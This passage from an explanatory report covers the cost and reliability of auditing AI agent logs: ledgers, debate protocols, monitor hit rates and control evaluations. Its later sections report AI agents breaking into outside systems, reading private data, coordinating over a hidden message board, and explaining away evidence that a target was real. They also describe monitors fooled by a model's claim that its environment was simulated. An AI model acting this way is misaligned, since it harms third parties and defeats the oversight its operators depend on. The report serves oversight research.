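of the time. With a six-minute audit, R is 0.1 and the agent works 91% of the time. With a two-hour audit, it works a third of the time.

Dividing one log among several auditors can shorten the wait, but it saves no money and loses some of the hindsight that makes a full audit worthwhile. If one auditor reads the call that copied a customer file and another reads the call that sent it out, neither may notice the leak.

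Operators can also audit episodes in parallel if the episodes are independent. With R = 2, an agent can rotate among three unrelated jobs, working on one while two auditors read the logs of the other two. The agent is never idle, although each job still takes three times as long as it would without audits. In general, an operator needs R auditors for every agent it wants to keep busy. Consecutive episodes of the same job can't overlap, because the gate makes each one wait for the previous episode's audit. Episodes that share a service or build on each other's output can't overlap either, since a failed audit of one casts doubt on the others.

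### The web-service audit in hours and dollars

The web-service agent's one-hour, $20 run left a log of 375,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a person needs 25 hours to read it, which costs $2,500 at $100 an hour. The audit therefore costs 125 times as much as the run and takes 25 times as long. Even if auditors read in shifts around the clock, the agent would work only one hour in every 26. A single auditor would need more than three working days. These estimates assume that the auditor reads the log as fast as ordinary prose and never pauses to look up a command or compare two files.

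A model can do the first reading. Suppose that it charges $10 per million tokens, or $5 for this log, and that it refers 2% of episodes to a person who reads the whole log. The average audit then costs

$5 + 0.02 × $2,500 = $55,

a ratio of 2.75. The person accounts for $50 of the $55, despite seeing only one episode in fifty. Changing the share of episodes that go to a person has a large effect:

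| Share of episodes a person reads | Average cost of an audit | Audit ratio in money |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5 | 0.25 |
| 0.6% | $20 | 1 |
| 2% | $55 | 2.75 |
| 6% | $155 | 7.75 |
| All | $2,505 | 125.25 |

Halving the model's price would save $2.50 per audit, while halving the number of referrals would save $25. A company that wants cheaper audits would therefore gain more from reducing false alarms than from finding cheaper tokens. A false alarm rate of 6% is realistic, since the boundary-auditing method described earlier interrupted 5 to 7% of comparable harmless runs when it used Claude Sonnet 5.

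The person could read only the passages that the model flagged. If these total 5,000 words, reading them takes 20 minutes and costs about $33, and the average cost of an audit falls below $6. But the person would then have little chance of noticing anything the model failed to flag.

Waiting times vary widely around the average. If the model needs six minutes, 49 episodes in 50 wait six minutes and the other one waits more than 25 hours. An auditing model of the same size as the agent does roughly as much arithmetic to read the log once as the agent did to produce it, although it finishes sooner. A smaller model does less, and reading the log five times takes five times as much.

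Audits also make short episodes more expensive, because an agent makes extra calls to find its way around again in each new episode, and somebody has to audit those calls too. If the cost of an audit is proportional to the length of the log, and the audit costs 2.75 times as much as the run, the total is 3.75 times the cost of the run alone. With audits included, the larger job described earlier costs about $548 as one run, $750 in episodes of 200 calls and $1,313 in episodes of 100 calls.

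### What sampling gives up

An auditor who checks one action in ten saves about 90% of the reading. Suppose that the agent took five bad actions, that any one of them would give it away, and that each action has an independent one-in-ten chance of a check. The probability that all five escape is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

so the auditor misses the misconduct 59% of the time. To reduce this to 5%, the auditor would have to check about 45% of the actions. If there was only one bad action, the figure rises to 95%, which is nearly a full audit.

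Auditors can improve on this by checking every action that changed something or sent data out, and sampling the rest. Most of the web-service agent's calls only read files or run tests, so the saving would still be large. But auditors often need to see those calls to understand the other calls. A message to a supplier may look innocent to an auditor who doesn't know that the agent had just read the customer table.

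### The cost of a real investigation

Wijk and colleagues, a team of three outside investigators, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They estimate that they used about $400,000 in API credits for model access, which OpenAI provided free. They had to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a message archive in 1.2 million pieces.

The credits come to roughly $300 per transcript, although some were spent on the archive. If the average transcript was 3 million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 195,000 hours to read the whole set, or nearly a century of full-time work. By the team's last visit, OpenAI had raised the team's limit to 400 million tokens a minute, enough for a model to process the same text in about ten minutes.

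Finding out whether the model had understood the text was much harder. The investigators' AI agents, which often managed further agents of their own, wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Much of it was hard to follow, and the agents often failed to highlight the most important findings. The investigators tried to check the analysis against the originals, but a message or a snippet of reasoning made little sense without a lot of context. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

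Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say the investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI in the time they had. The $400,000 therefore paid for a review that they could only partly verify. They were answering seven agreed questions about the incident, which is easier than clearing each of the 1,300 runs. The cost of the original runs is not public, so outsiders can't calculate the ratio of audit cost to run cost.

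At $300 per transcript, Anthropic's 2026 scan of 481 million transcripts would have cost more than $140 billion. Reviews on that scale, including OpenAI's routine monitoring, therefore have to be far less thorough for each transcript.

### Code review under the same pressure

Software companies have run into a similar bottleneck in code review, where one programmer checks another's proposed change, called a pull request, before it joins the shared code. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

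Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Across the company, pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, but reviewers grew to only 1.5 times theirs, so each reviewer's load doubled. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

People did more reviewing in total, but the company coped mostly by moving review to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

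The code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, as did the number of follow-up fixes. This may mean that much of the earlier review was unnecessary, or that automated review was good enough to replace it. But these measures are coarse, and a change that subtly weakens security could stay in the code for years. He and colleagues also point out that a steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality once review has become more lenient.

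*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), based on a survey of developers, reports that the extra volume can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Some companies no longer ask people to keep up. The study quotes a rule StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

These reviewers only had to read the finished code. In a full audit, they would also have to read the log of how the agent wrote it, which could be thousands of times longer than a 61-line change. If a company adopts the audit scheme and then doubles the number of episodes without adding auditors, it is likely to see the same drift towards silent approval, and its records will still show that somebody approved every episode.

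### Writing a ledger once and checking it many times

Much of the cost of auditing comes from rereading the same log. An auditor may need to check it against several rules, and the company may add another months later. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to avoid the rereading. A model called the writer reads the transcript once and produces a ledger, a short factual account of what the agent did. The writer isn't told which rules will matter and is instructed to make no judgements. Later, a model called the reader receives one rule and the ledger, without the transcript, and returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

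Let w be the cost of writing the ledger, f the cost of checking one rule against the full transcript, and l the cost of checking it against the ledger. The ledger saves money once the number of rules, k, satisfies

k > w/(f − l).

On SHADE-Arena, a test suite in which some agents carry out a hidden harmful task alongside their assigned one, building the ledger took about 32,000 tokens (w). Checking one rule took about 30,000 tokens with the full transcript (f) and about 2,100 with the ledger (l). The ledger therefore used fewer tokens in total from the second rule onward. For eight rules, it took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens, compared with 240,000 for rereading the transcript each time. Transcripts in another suite were much shorter, and the ledger saved only about half the tokens over seven rules.

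Reading the shorter ledger instead of the full transcript often made the reader more accurate. Across 900 transcripts from three test suites, a 12-billion-parameter reader did at least as well with the ledger on all eight sets of rules, and clearly better on four. The largest gains came on rules written in plain words, without the names of the agent's tools. The ledger also helped with a SHADE-Arena rule against emailing anyone the user had not mentioned. To apply that rule, the reader has to compare each recipient with the user's messages, which is easier in a page or two than in a 28,000-token transcript.

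Accuracy was still too low for a gate. For rules that depend on several facts, Nagarajan and colleagues set the threshold to flag no more than 10% of harmless runs. At that threshold, the ledger reader caught 60% of violations. Reading the full transcript, a larger model caught 45% and the small model caught 6%.

Ledgers failed when the writer left out details needed to check a later rule. Of 611 actions that involved a recipient, an amount or a file, the better type of ledger recorded that detail alongside the action in 71%. Readers of ledgers also did worse than readers of full transcripts when the evidence was in long command outputs or the rule concerned the content of a message. The web-service log would contain many such outputs and messages. Nagarajan and colleagues did not test agents that try to mislead the writer. They advise organisations to keep the original transcripts, because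 an omission from the ledger affects every later check.

A gate usually applies the company's existing rules, and one reading can cover many of them. When the researchers put ten rules into a single request, rereading the transcript cost about as much as using a ledger and was about as accurate. A ledger is more useful for tracking carry-over between episodes. Auditing ten web-service logs and rereading all the earlier ones each time took 27.5 million tokens. If the auditor instead read each new log in full, along with a 25,000-token ledger of each earlier one, the total would be about 11.4 million tokens, including a separate reading of every log to write its ledger. However, nobody has shown that ledgers work on logs this long, and a plan that spans several episodes may depend on details that a ledger omits.

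### When checking is cheaper than doing

Some work is much easier to check than to do. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on training AI, gives the example of Sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) makes the same point about finding the prime factors of a very large number, and argues that an unreliable AI is acceptable for such problems because people can easily reject its wrong answers.

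Matrix multiplication shows how small the audit ratio can be. Multiplying two n × n tables of numbers, A and B, takes n³ multiplications by the ordinary method. Suppose an untrusted computer returns a table C as the product A × B. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to test C. The checker picks a random column r of zeros and ones, calculates B × r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C × r. The test takes about 3n² multiplications, and a wrong C fails it at least half the time.

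For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the computer returns 51 in place of 50. There are four possible columns r:

| r | A × (B × r) | C × r | Error exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
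| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

Each new random column halves the chance of missing the error, so 20 tests reduce it to less than one in a million. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, the tests take about 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the original calculation, so the audit ratio is 0.06. The ratio stays that low even if the computer cheats, provided that it can't predict the random columns.

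Machine-checked proofs are another favourable case. A mathematician or an AI may need years to find a proof, but a program such as Lean can verify each step against fixed rules. Nobody has to trust the proof's author or follow its reasoning. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean only checks that the proof establishes the statement as written.

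Both methods rely on an exact definition of a correct answer. Part of the web-service agent's job comes close to having one, since the company can load the website and see whether it works. But the audit also has to establish that the agent did nothing else it shouldn't have. That requirement has no exact definition, and it covers all 200 calls and everything they affected.

Checking an agent's work can be harder than doing it. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. In practice, people avoid this difficulty by insisting on programs that are easy to check. Operators can likewise require agents to write short, plain scripts, and fail any episode the auditor can't follow, even if it contains no misconduct. They would lose some good work, but the auditor would not have to work out what every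 obscure script does.

Confirming a suspicion can take much longer than forming it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify*, studied 300 runs in which an AI agent looked for security flaws in real programs. Checking a suspected flaw took 11.1 times as long as thinking of one, and checking took up 73.8% of the total time. In an average run, the agent suspected 32 flaws and began to check 24 of them. It abandoned 63% of the checks it began.

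The researchers then protected programs by adding harmless code that looked dangerous. The agents spent roughly a third to a half of their output tokens on these decoys and found 39 to 60% fewer real flaws. Even when warned about the decoys, an agent found 37% fewer flaws than one given the same warning but no decoys. An auditor with a fixed budget has the same weakness. If a log contains many odd but harmless steps, by accident or by design, the auditor may run out of time before reaching the step that matters.

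### Yudkowsky and Christiano on checking a more capable AI

So far, the auditor has been able to understand the agent's work given enough time. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this would stop being true of the outputs that matter most. He considers whether an AI more intelligent than people in the area where it works could safely perform a "pivotal act", a decisive action that would protect the world from other dangerous AI systems.

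Yudkowsky argues that no output is both powerful enough to be pivotal and simple enough for people to check first. A more intelligent AI considers options that people would not think of, so they can't check all the possibilities it examined. Its output takes effect in the real world, which people only partly understand, so reading a plan doesn't tell them what it will do. And if people can't already perform the pivotal act themselves, the AI's plan must rely on knowledge they lack, which they would need to judge the plan.

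He compares this with showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century. The person could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physical laws that nobody knew then. An auditor might likewise read every line of a complete log and miss the harm in it.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, replied in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calling the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that it does not match experience in research and development, where checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field.

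Christiano also rejected the idea that everything depends on one pivotal act. He argued that AI systems could reduce the danger by contributing to safety research and by demonstrating convincingly what an uncontrolled AI might do, and that no single contribution would have to be decisive. If so, people would mostly check a long series of ordinary results, each slightly ahead of what they already knew, and would rarely face a plan as foreign as the air conditioner. The two writers agree on more than this exchange suggests. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* begins with a long list of shared views, including that AI has a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity.

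*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces much of its author's disagreement with Christiano to an ambiguity in the claim that checking is easier than doing. The claim is comparative, but the essay suggests that Christiano's underlying intuition is the stronger one that checking is generally easy. An audit scheme needs something close to the stronger claim, because an auditor can still miss the flaw when the audit ratio is 0.5 and checking takes less effort than doing.

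Experience in research and development is also imperfect evidence about an agent that intends to deceive. Most engineers want their products to work, and their mistakes are not designed to escape the person who checks them. Even honest mistakes can go unnoticed for years: mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map for eleven years before one of them found the error. On the other hand, Yudkowsky's conclusion does not follow for work that people can divide into parts they understand. It matters little for repairing a web service, and matters more when auditors have to approve plans based on discoveries that only the AI has made.

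### What debate protocols prove and assume

A person who can't find a flaw may still recognise it when somebody points it out. To use this, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two AIs debate in front of a human judge, with one defending an answer and the other attacking it. If they disagree about a large piece of software, for example, they can narrow the dispute to one function, then to one line, and finally to which version of a library the company has installed, so that the judge only has to look up the version.

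The original theory of debate assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might need an impractical amount of computation to win. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols that remove this assumption. In the simplest case, one model writes out every step of its argument and the other points to a step it considers wrong. The judge then examines that step.

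For a calculation of T steps that needs S units of memory, they proved that the honest debater's work grows in proportion to T log T, only slightly faster than the calculation itself. The work of the program that runs the debate grows in proportion to S log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant. In principle, a person could settle a dispute over a thousand-page contract by reading a fixed number of sentences, and the same number would be enough for a contract ten times as long. The audit ratio in human time would then fall as the work became longer.

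Other theorems show that a weak checker can verify a powerful computer's work by reading very little of it, but they require the task to be mathematically precise. Some of the best-known ones fail when part of the task is to consult human judgement. Having two models compete avoids this problem.

The result holds only if the model can set out its whole argument in steps that people could check given enough time, which is a demanding condition. The models must also be able to predict what a person would say about a step, because consulting people throughout the debate would cost too much. In ordinary use after training, no person takes part, and the first model's answer stands, even if it is flawed, unless the second model finds the flaw.

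Debates that divide a problem into smaller and smaller parts don't require anyone to write out the full argument, but they are vulnerable to the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into many hard ones. Both sides may know that there is an error somewhere, but neither can find it, so the honest debater can't show it to the judge. Researchers saw this in experiments before theorists addressed it.

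In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules to deal with this. One debater, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick one probability and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. The estimator no longer has to find the hidden error, because if neither side can tell where it is, the prover can't show that any particular probability is wrong, and the estimator wins.

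"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a comparable amount of computation. For an honest prover to win, the argument must also be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects a true claim, which is the safer mistake. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because it defined stability using the wrong kind of probability, and three of the paper's six authors found and corrected the error.

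A clean audit could easily fail the stability condition. Suppose the web-service agent's defender argues that the episode was harmless because each of its 200 calls was harmless. If the estimator gives each call an independent 99.9% chance of being harmless, the chance that the whole episode was harmless is 82%. At 99% per call, it is 13%. Nobody can judge a command precisely enough to distinguish 99% from 99.9%. The defender would need evidence that covers many calls at once, such as a comparison of the disk before and after the episode, or proof that the agent had no access to the customer table.

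Debate would save human time but add computation, since two capable models would have to argue about every episode. Both sets of proofs also assume that each debater tries to win. In his essay, Yudkowsky warns that an AI asked to check another's design could approve it in return for a share of the benefits. Under the debate rules, the models have nothing to share because one side's gain is the other's loss, but a trained model may care about something other than its score. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents risked failing their own tasks so that other copies could learn from the attempt.

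## How reliably auditors find misconduct

An auditor can clear a bad episode or flag a harmless one. The hit rate, h, is the share of bad episodes that the auditor flags, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless episodes flagged. To judge how likely a flagged episode is to be bad, operators also need the base rate, b, the share of all episodes that are bad.

Suppose that one episode in 10,000 is bad, and that the auditor flags 95% of bad episodes and 1% of harmless ones. A million episodes then give these results:

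| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct. In general, the share of correct alarms is

h · b / (h · b + f · (1 − b)).

When bad episodes are rare, the share of alarms that are correct depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. A perfect hit rate would add only five correct alarms to the 95. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false alarms, and nearly 9% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

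The chance that an episode is bad is one in 10,000 before the audit and about one in 198,000 once the auditor has cleared it. Most of the safety comes from the low base rate, because an auditor who cleared every episode unread would be right 99.99% of the time.

A second auditor can recheck the flagged logs. Suppose that this auditor recognises 90% of the bad ones and wrongly upholds the flag on 1% of the harmless ones. About 86 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain. Nearly half of the alarms would then be correct, but the two auditors together would catch 85.5% of the bad logs, down from 95% with the first auditor alone. If the second auditor is a person and each log is as long as the web-service agent's, reading the 10,094 flagged logs would take about 250,000 hours.

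The base rate also varies with the task. ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board were among those 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. If the base rate in the example were 47 times as high, about 31% of the same auditor's alarms would be correct. A company that knows which tasks may be impossible has good reason to read the logs from those tasks most carefully.

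### Anthropic's searches of old transcripts

OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on July 21, 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for runs in which a Claude model had reached the internet, and it stopped all of these evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents among 141,006 runs, including the one in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package. The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

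The earliest of them dated from April. Anthropic took a day to find them once it looked, but it had gone about three months without looking.

Anthropic had an AI agent search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agent missed a group of transcripts in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic came across this group in August while collecting material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The group contained a fourth incident, from January.

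In that run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The model recognised that it could no longer complete the task and tried to end the run, but a configuration error in the test software prevented this. It tried seven more times. Meanwhile, it found a machine belonging to an outside organisation, used a password stored there to become an administrator, collected more login details and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it ran out of tokens.

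An auditor who read this log would have seen eight attempts to quit, which could have served as a warning. The July search failed because it left the log out. Requiring auditors to read every log before the next episode starts would have prevented that failure, but it would not help when an auditor reads a log and misunderstands it.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training runs, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

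The scan's result is good evidence that Anthropic's records don't contain many more incidents of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence about misconduct that leaves no sign of internet access, because the first stage would have discarded it. Finding the four known incidents again was also an easy test, since Anthropic knew about them when it designed the scan. The result also doesn't cover tests that other organisations ran. For example, AISI had reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a test where AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

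Even if the second stage had wrongly flagged only 1% of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had to check 92,000 false alarms to find seven bad runs.

### Testing monitors on known incidents

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. The live-blocking classifier it built in August caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The cyber classifiers that protect its released models would have stopped all three incidents it disclosed in July, within the first 7,000 tokens. But they were probably reacting to the instructions, which described a hacking exercise, so they would have stopped a well-behaved model too. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, many of them from before the model reached the internet.

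Two other monitors gave more varied results. Auto mode, a safeguard in Anthropic's coding product, checks each action before it runs and lets the agent try something else after a block. The after-the-fact monitor has Claude Opus 4.8 read what an agent did, and a second filter checks what it flags. Anthropic reports these results for the three July incidents:

| Model in the incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | After-the-fact monitor |
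|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Would probably have missed the incident; flagged about 1% of actions |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Would have caught it; flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Would have caught it, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

The after-the-fact monitor missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was simulated, and the monitor relied on this claim and classified the attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning text and gave the monitor only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

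The monitor needed to see the reasoning to catch the internal model's misconduct, because that was where the model recognised that it had attacked a real company. When the monitor saw only the instructions, tool calls and results, it flagged nothing, perhaps because it is hard to tell from them that anyone was harmed.

An auditor could therefore read each log once with the reasoning text and once without, and flag the episode if either reading raises a concern. That would have caught all three incidents. If each reading has a 1% false-alarm rate, the combined rate is at most 2%, so in the earlier example the operators might have to deal with nearly 20,000 false alarms to catch a few more bad episodes.

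A rate per action can also mislead. If 1% applies to the whole Mythos 5 run of 1,881 actions, the monitor flagged about 19 of them. One correct flag is enough to reject an episode if someone follows it up. But if harmless runs of that length also get a dozen flags, 19 will not stand out.

These incidents are too few to establish a hit rate. An auditor who catches half of all bad episodes has a one in 16 chance of catching four out of four. To be 95% confident that the hit rate is above 95%, operators would need an auditor to catch 59 different bad episodes without a miss, and those episodes would have to resemble future ones. Companies also improve their monitors after an incident, which makes that incident a poor test of the improved monitor. OpenAI reported that its reasoning monitor would have caught the Hugging Face attack early, but it had first tuned the monitor to recognise the kinds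 of behaviour seen in that attack.

### Why Anthropic withdrew its first account

In July, Anthropic wrote that its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they attacked were simulations. Anthropic therefore blamed the test set-up more than the models.

In September it withdrew this judgement and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Much of the new evidence came from experiments on the Mythos 5 run.

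Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown each tool result from the run in isolation, judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly made that judgment in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but during the attack it mostly explained it away or ignored the question of whether the system was real.

Another experiment tested whether the model's stated belief affected what it did. Anthropic re-ran the model from just before it committed to publishing the package, with added evidence that the internet was real. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of re-runs, the same as before. It stopped publishing by the original route only when told outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet,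 and it then looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of re-runs.

Anthropic also paused the transcript at various points and asked the model whether it was causing real harm. The model acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time when questioned ordinarily and 27% of the time when told its answer was a private note. An auditor who interviews an agent about its conduct may therefore get different answers depending on who the agent expects will read them.

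Claude Opus 4.7 also gave unstable answers in interviews. It answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had permission to enter the real company's system. When Anthropic then asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not.

The experiments support the conclusion that Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue and was willing to cause harm to finish its task, but they don't prove that it was lying. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, and its readings of the model's internal activity were only weakly suggestive. Anthropic also used AI graders to classify many of the answers and could not check them all by hand.

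The July search had found the right runs, so the mistake was in the diagnosis. The diagnosis matters because a company may repair the network and restart the same model if it blames a misconfiguration, but it has to do something about the model if it blames the model's recklessness.

### OpenAI's monitors and the warnings it missed

OpenAI had been monitoring its internal coding agents for months before the Hugging Face attack. IT Brief UK reported that the monitor examined tens of millions of runs in its first five months. About 1,000 runs triggered alerts of moderate severity, many because OpenAI staff had provoked misconduct to test the system. No real run triggered an alert of the highest severity. OpenAI aimed to get serious cases to a human reviewer within 30 minutes.

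At most one run in 10,000 raised such an alert, so the false-alarm rate at that level was at least a hundred times lower than in the opening example. That makes human review practical. But a monitor that misses most misconduct would also raise few alerts. OpenAI's evidence against this possibility was that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported independently, as well as some they had not. Employees can report only what they notice, so how much well-hidden misconduct the monitor caught remained unknown.

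A monitor also misses misconduct in any run it doesn't read. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that METR estimated 99.2% of the internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring. For other internal agents using OpenAI's strongest models, the estimate was roughly 75 to 94%, with a lot of uncertainty. If a monitor reads 75% of runs and catches 95% of the bad ones it reads, it catches about 71% of all bad runs. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that a three-week outside test, with coverage as one of its main subjects, found several new weaknesses in the system as it stood on July 21.

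OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's reasoning monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. People and ordinary security tools still detected several warning signs.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool detected an agent scanning the research network for ways into other machines. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and discovered that its agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

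The package service's outage on July 4 gave the company another chance to find the misconduct. But according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, and the evaluations resumed on July 7.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had had an intrusion. OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that the intruder might be its own agents.

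Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* gives the same sequence and describes it as a failure both to notice and to act. The failure to act seems more important here, because the staff who responded on June 27 had correctly identified both the agents and the message board. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but in a summary published the same day it wrote that they "should have".

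For a gate, a hit counts only if somebody notices the problem, recognises that it is serious and stops the agent. Suppose that each of these happens 80% of the time, given that the one before it has. The effective hit rate is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%,

even though the company notices four problems in every five.

OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. On June 27 the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would have been expected to pause it unless they could show that the alert was false, assuming that the alert counted as severe. This change should raise the effective hit rate, but false alarms will also interrupt more legitimate work.

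After the attack, OpenAI searched the reasoning, actions and outputs of millions of past runs. It found that complex cheating, tampering with infrastructure and serious forms of unauthorised communication had all increased during training runs that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. The evidence was in the logs while the model was being trained, but OpenAI had not yet searched for it. On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

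The delays at the two companies ranged from days to months:

| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When the company found it |
|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August |
| Three other Claude models attacked real organisations | April at the earliest | July 24 |
| OpenAI's agents began leaving each other messages | May 12 | Late May, by one team |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers | July 11 | July 20 |

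The late-May sighting had the second-shortest delay in the table but helped the least. If the rules had required an audit and a decision before the next run, the team that saw the message board would at least have had to tell someone who could stop the evaluation.

### People who dismiss correct alarms

Human reviewers at Anthropic have also dismissed correct flags from automated monitors as false positives. The monitors had flagged flaws in some training environments, the tasks and simulated surroundings in which a model practises. Such flaws can reward cheating or make a task impossible, and Anthropic considers them a major cause of misconduct. After reviewers dismissed the flags, the models went on training in those environments for longer than they should have.

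By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its reviewers could check them, and a person had to decide what to do about each one that was flagged. It froze changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of its environments for problems that needed fixing. Because flaws were this common, a flag deserved far more trust than an alarm in the opening example. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

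Reviewers are more tempted to dismiss alarms when bad cases are rare. In the opening example, a reviewer who dismissed all 10,094 alarms unread would be right 99% of the time and would still let every bad episode through. Accuracy is therefore a poor way to assess reviewers. Operators can instead mix logs with known misconduct into the real ones and count how many each reviewer recognises. Finding 90 of 100 suggests that a reviewer catches about 90% of misconduct of the planted kind. The planted logs also give reviewers a reason to keep reading, since they will see bad cases more often than once in a hundred logs.

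An auditing model won't get tired, but it may be unable to make some judgements. For example, if a research agent deliberately proposes a weak experiment, the log may contain no forbidden action. To catch this, the auditor has to recognise that a better experiment was available, which takes expert judgement of the research.

### What control evaluations measure

Real incidents are too rare to measure an auditor's hit rate, so researchers create bad episodes on purpose. In a control evaluation, one team tells a model to pursue a harmful aim while it does an ordinary task, and another team tries to catch it. The researchers know which episodes are bad, so they can count hits and false alarms. They can also measure how much useful work the oversight prevents. SHADE-Arena, the test suite on which Nagarajan and colleagues tested their ledgers, contains tasks of this kind.

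Other evaluations measure how often a model misbehaves without being told to. Anthropic recreated the conditions of its incidents in a simulation, with a task that the model could solve only by going outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. These rates can't be used as base rates for ordinary work, because the simulation was designed to provoke misconduct and, in every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly described its surroundings as at least partly fake. A control evaluation assumes that the model will misbehave, so it doesn't need to estimate how often that would happen.

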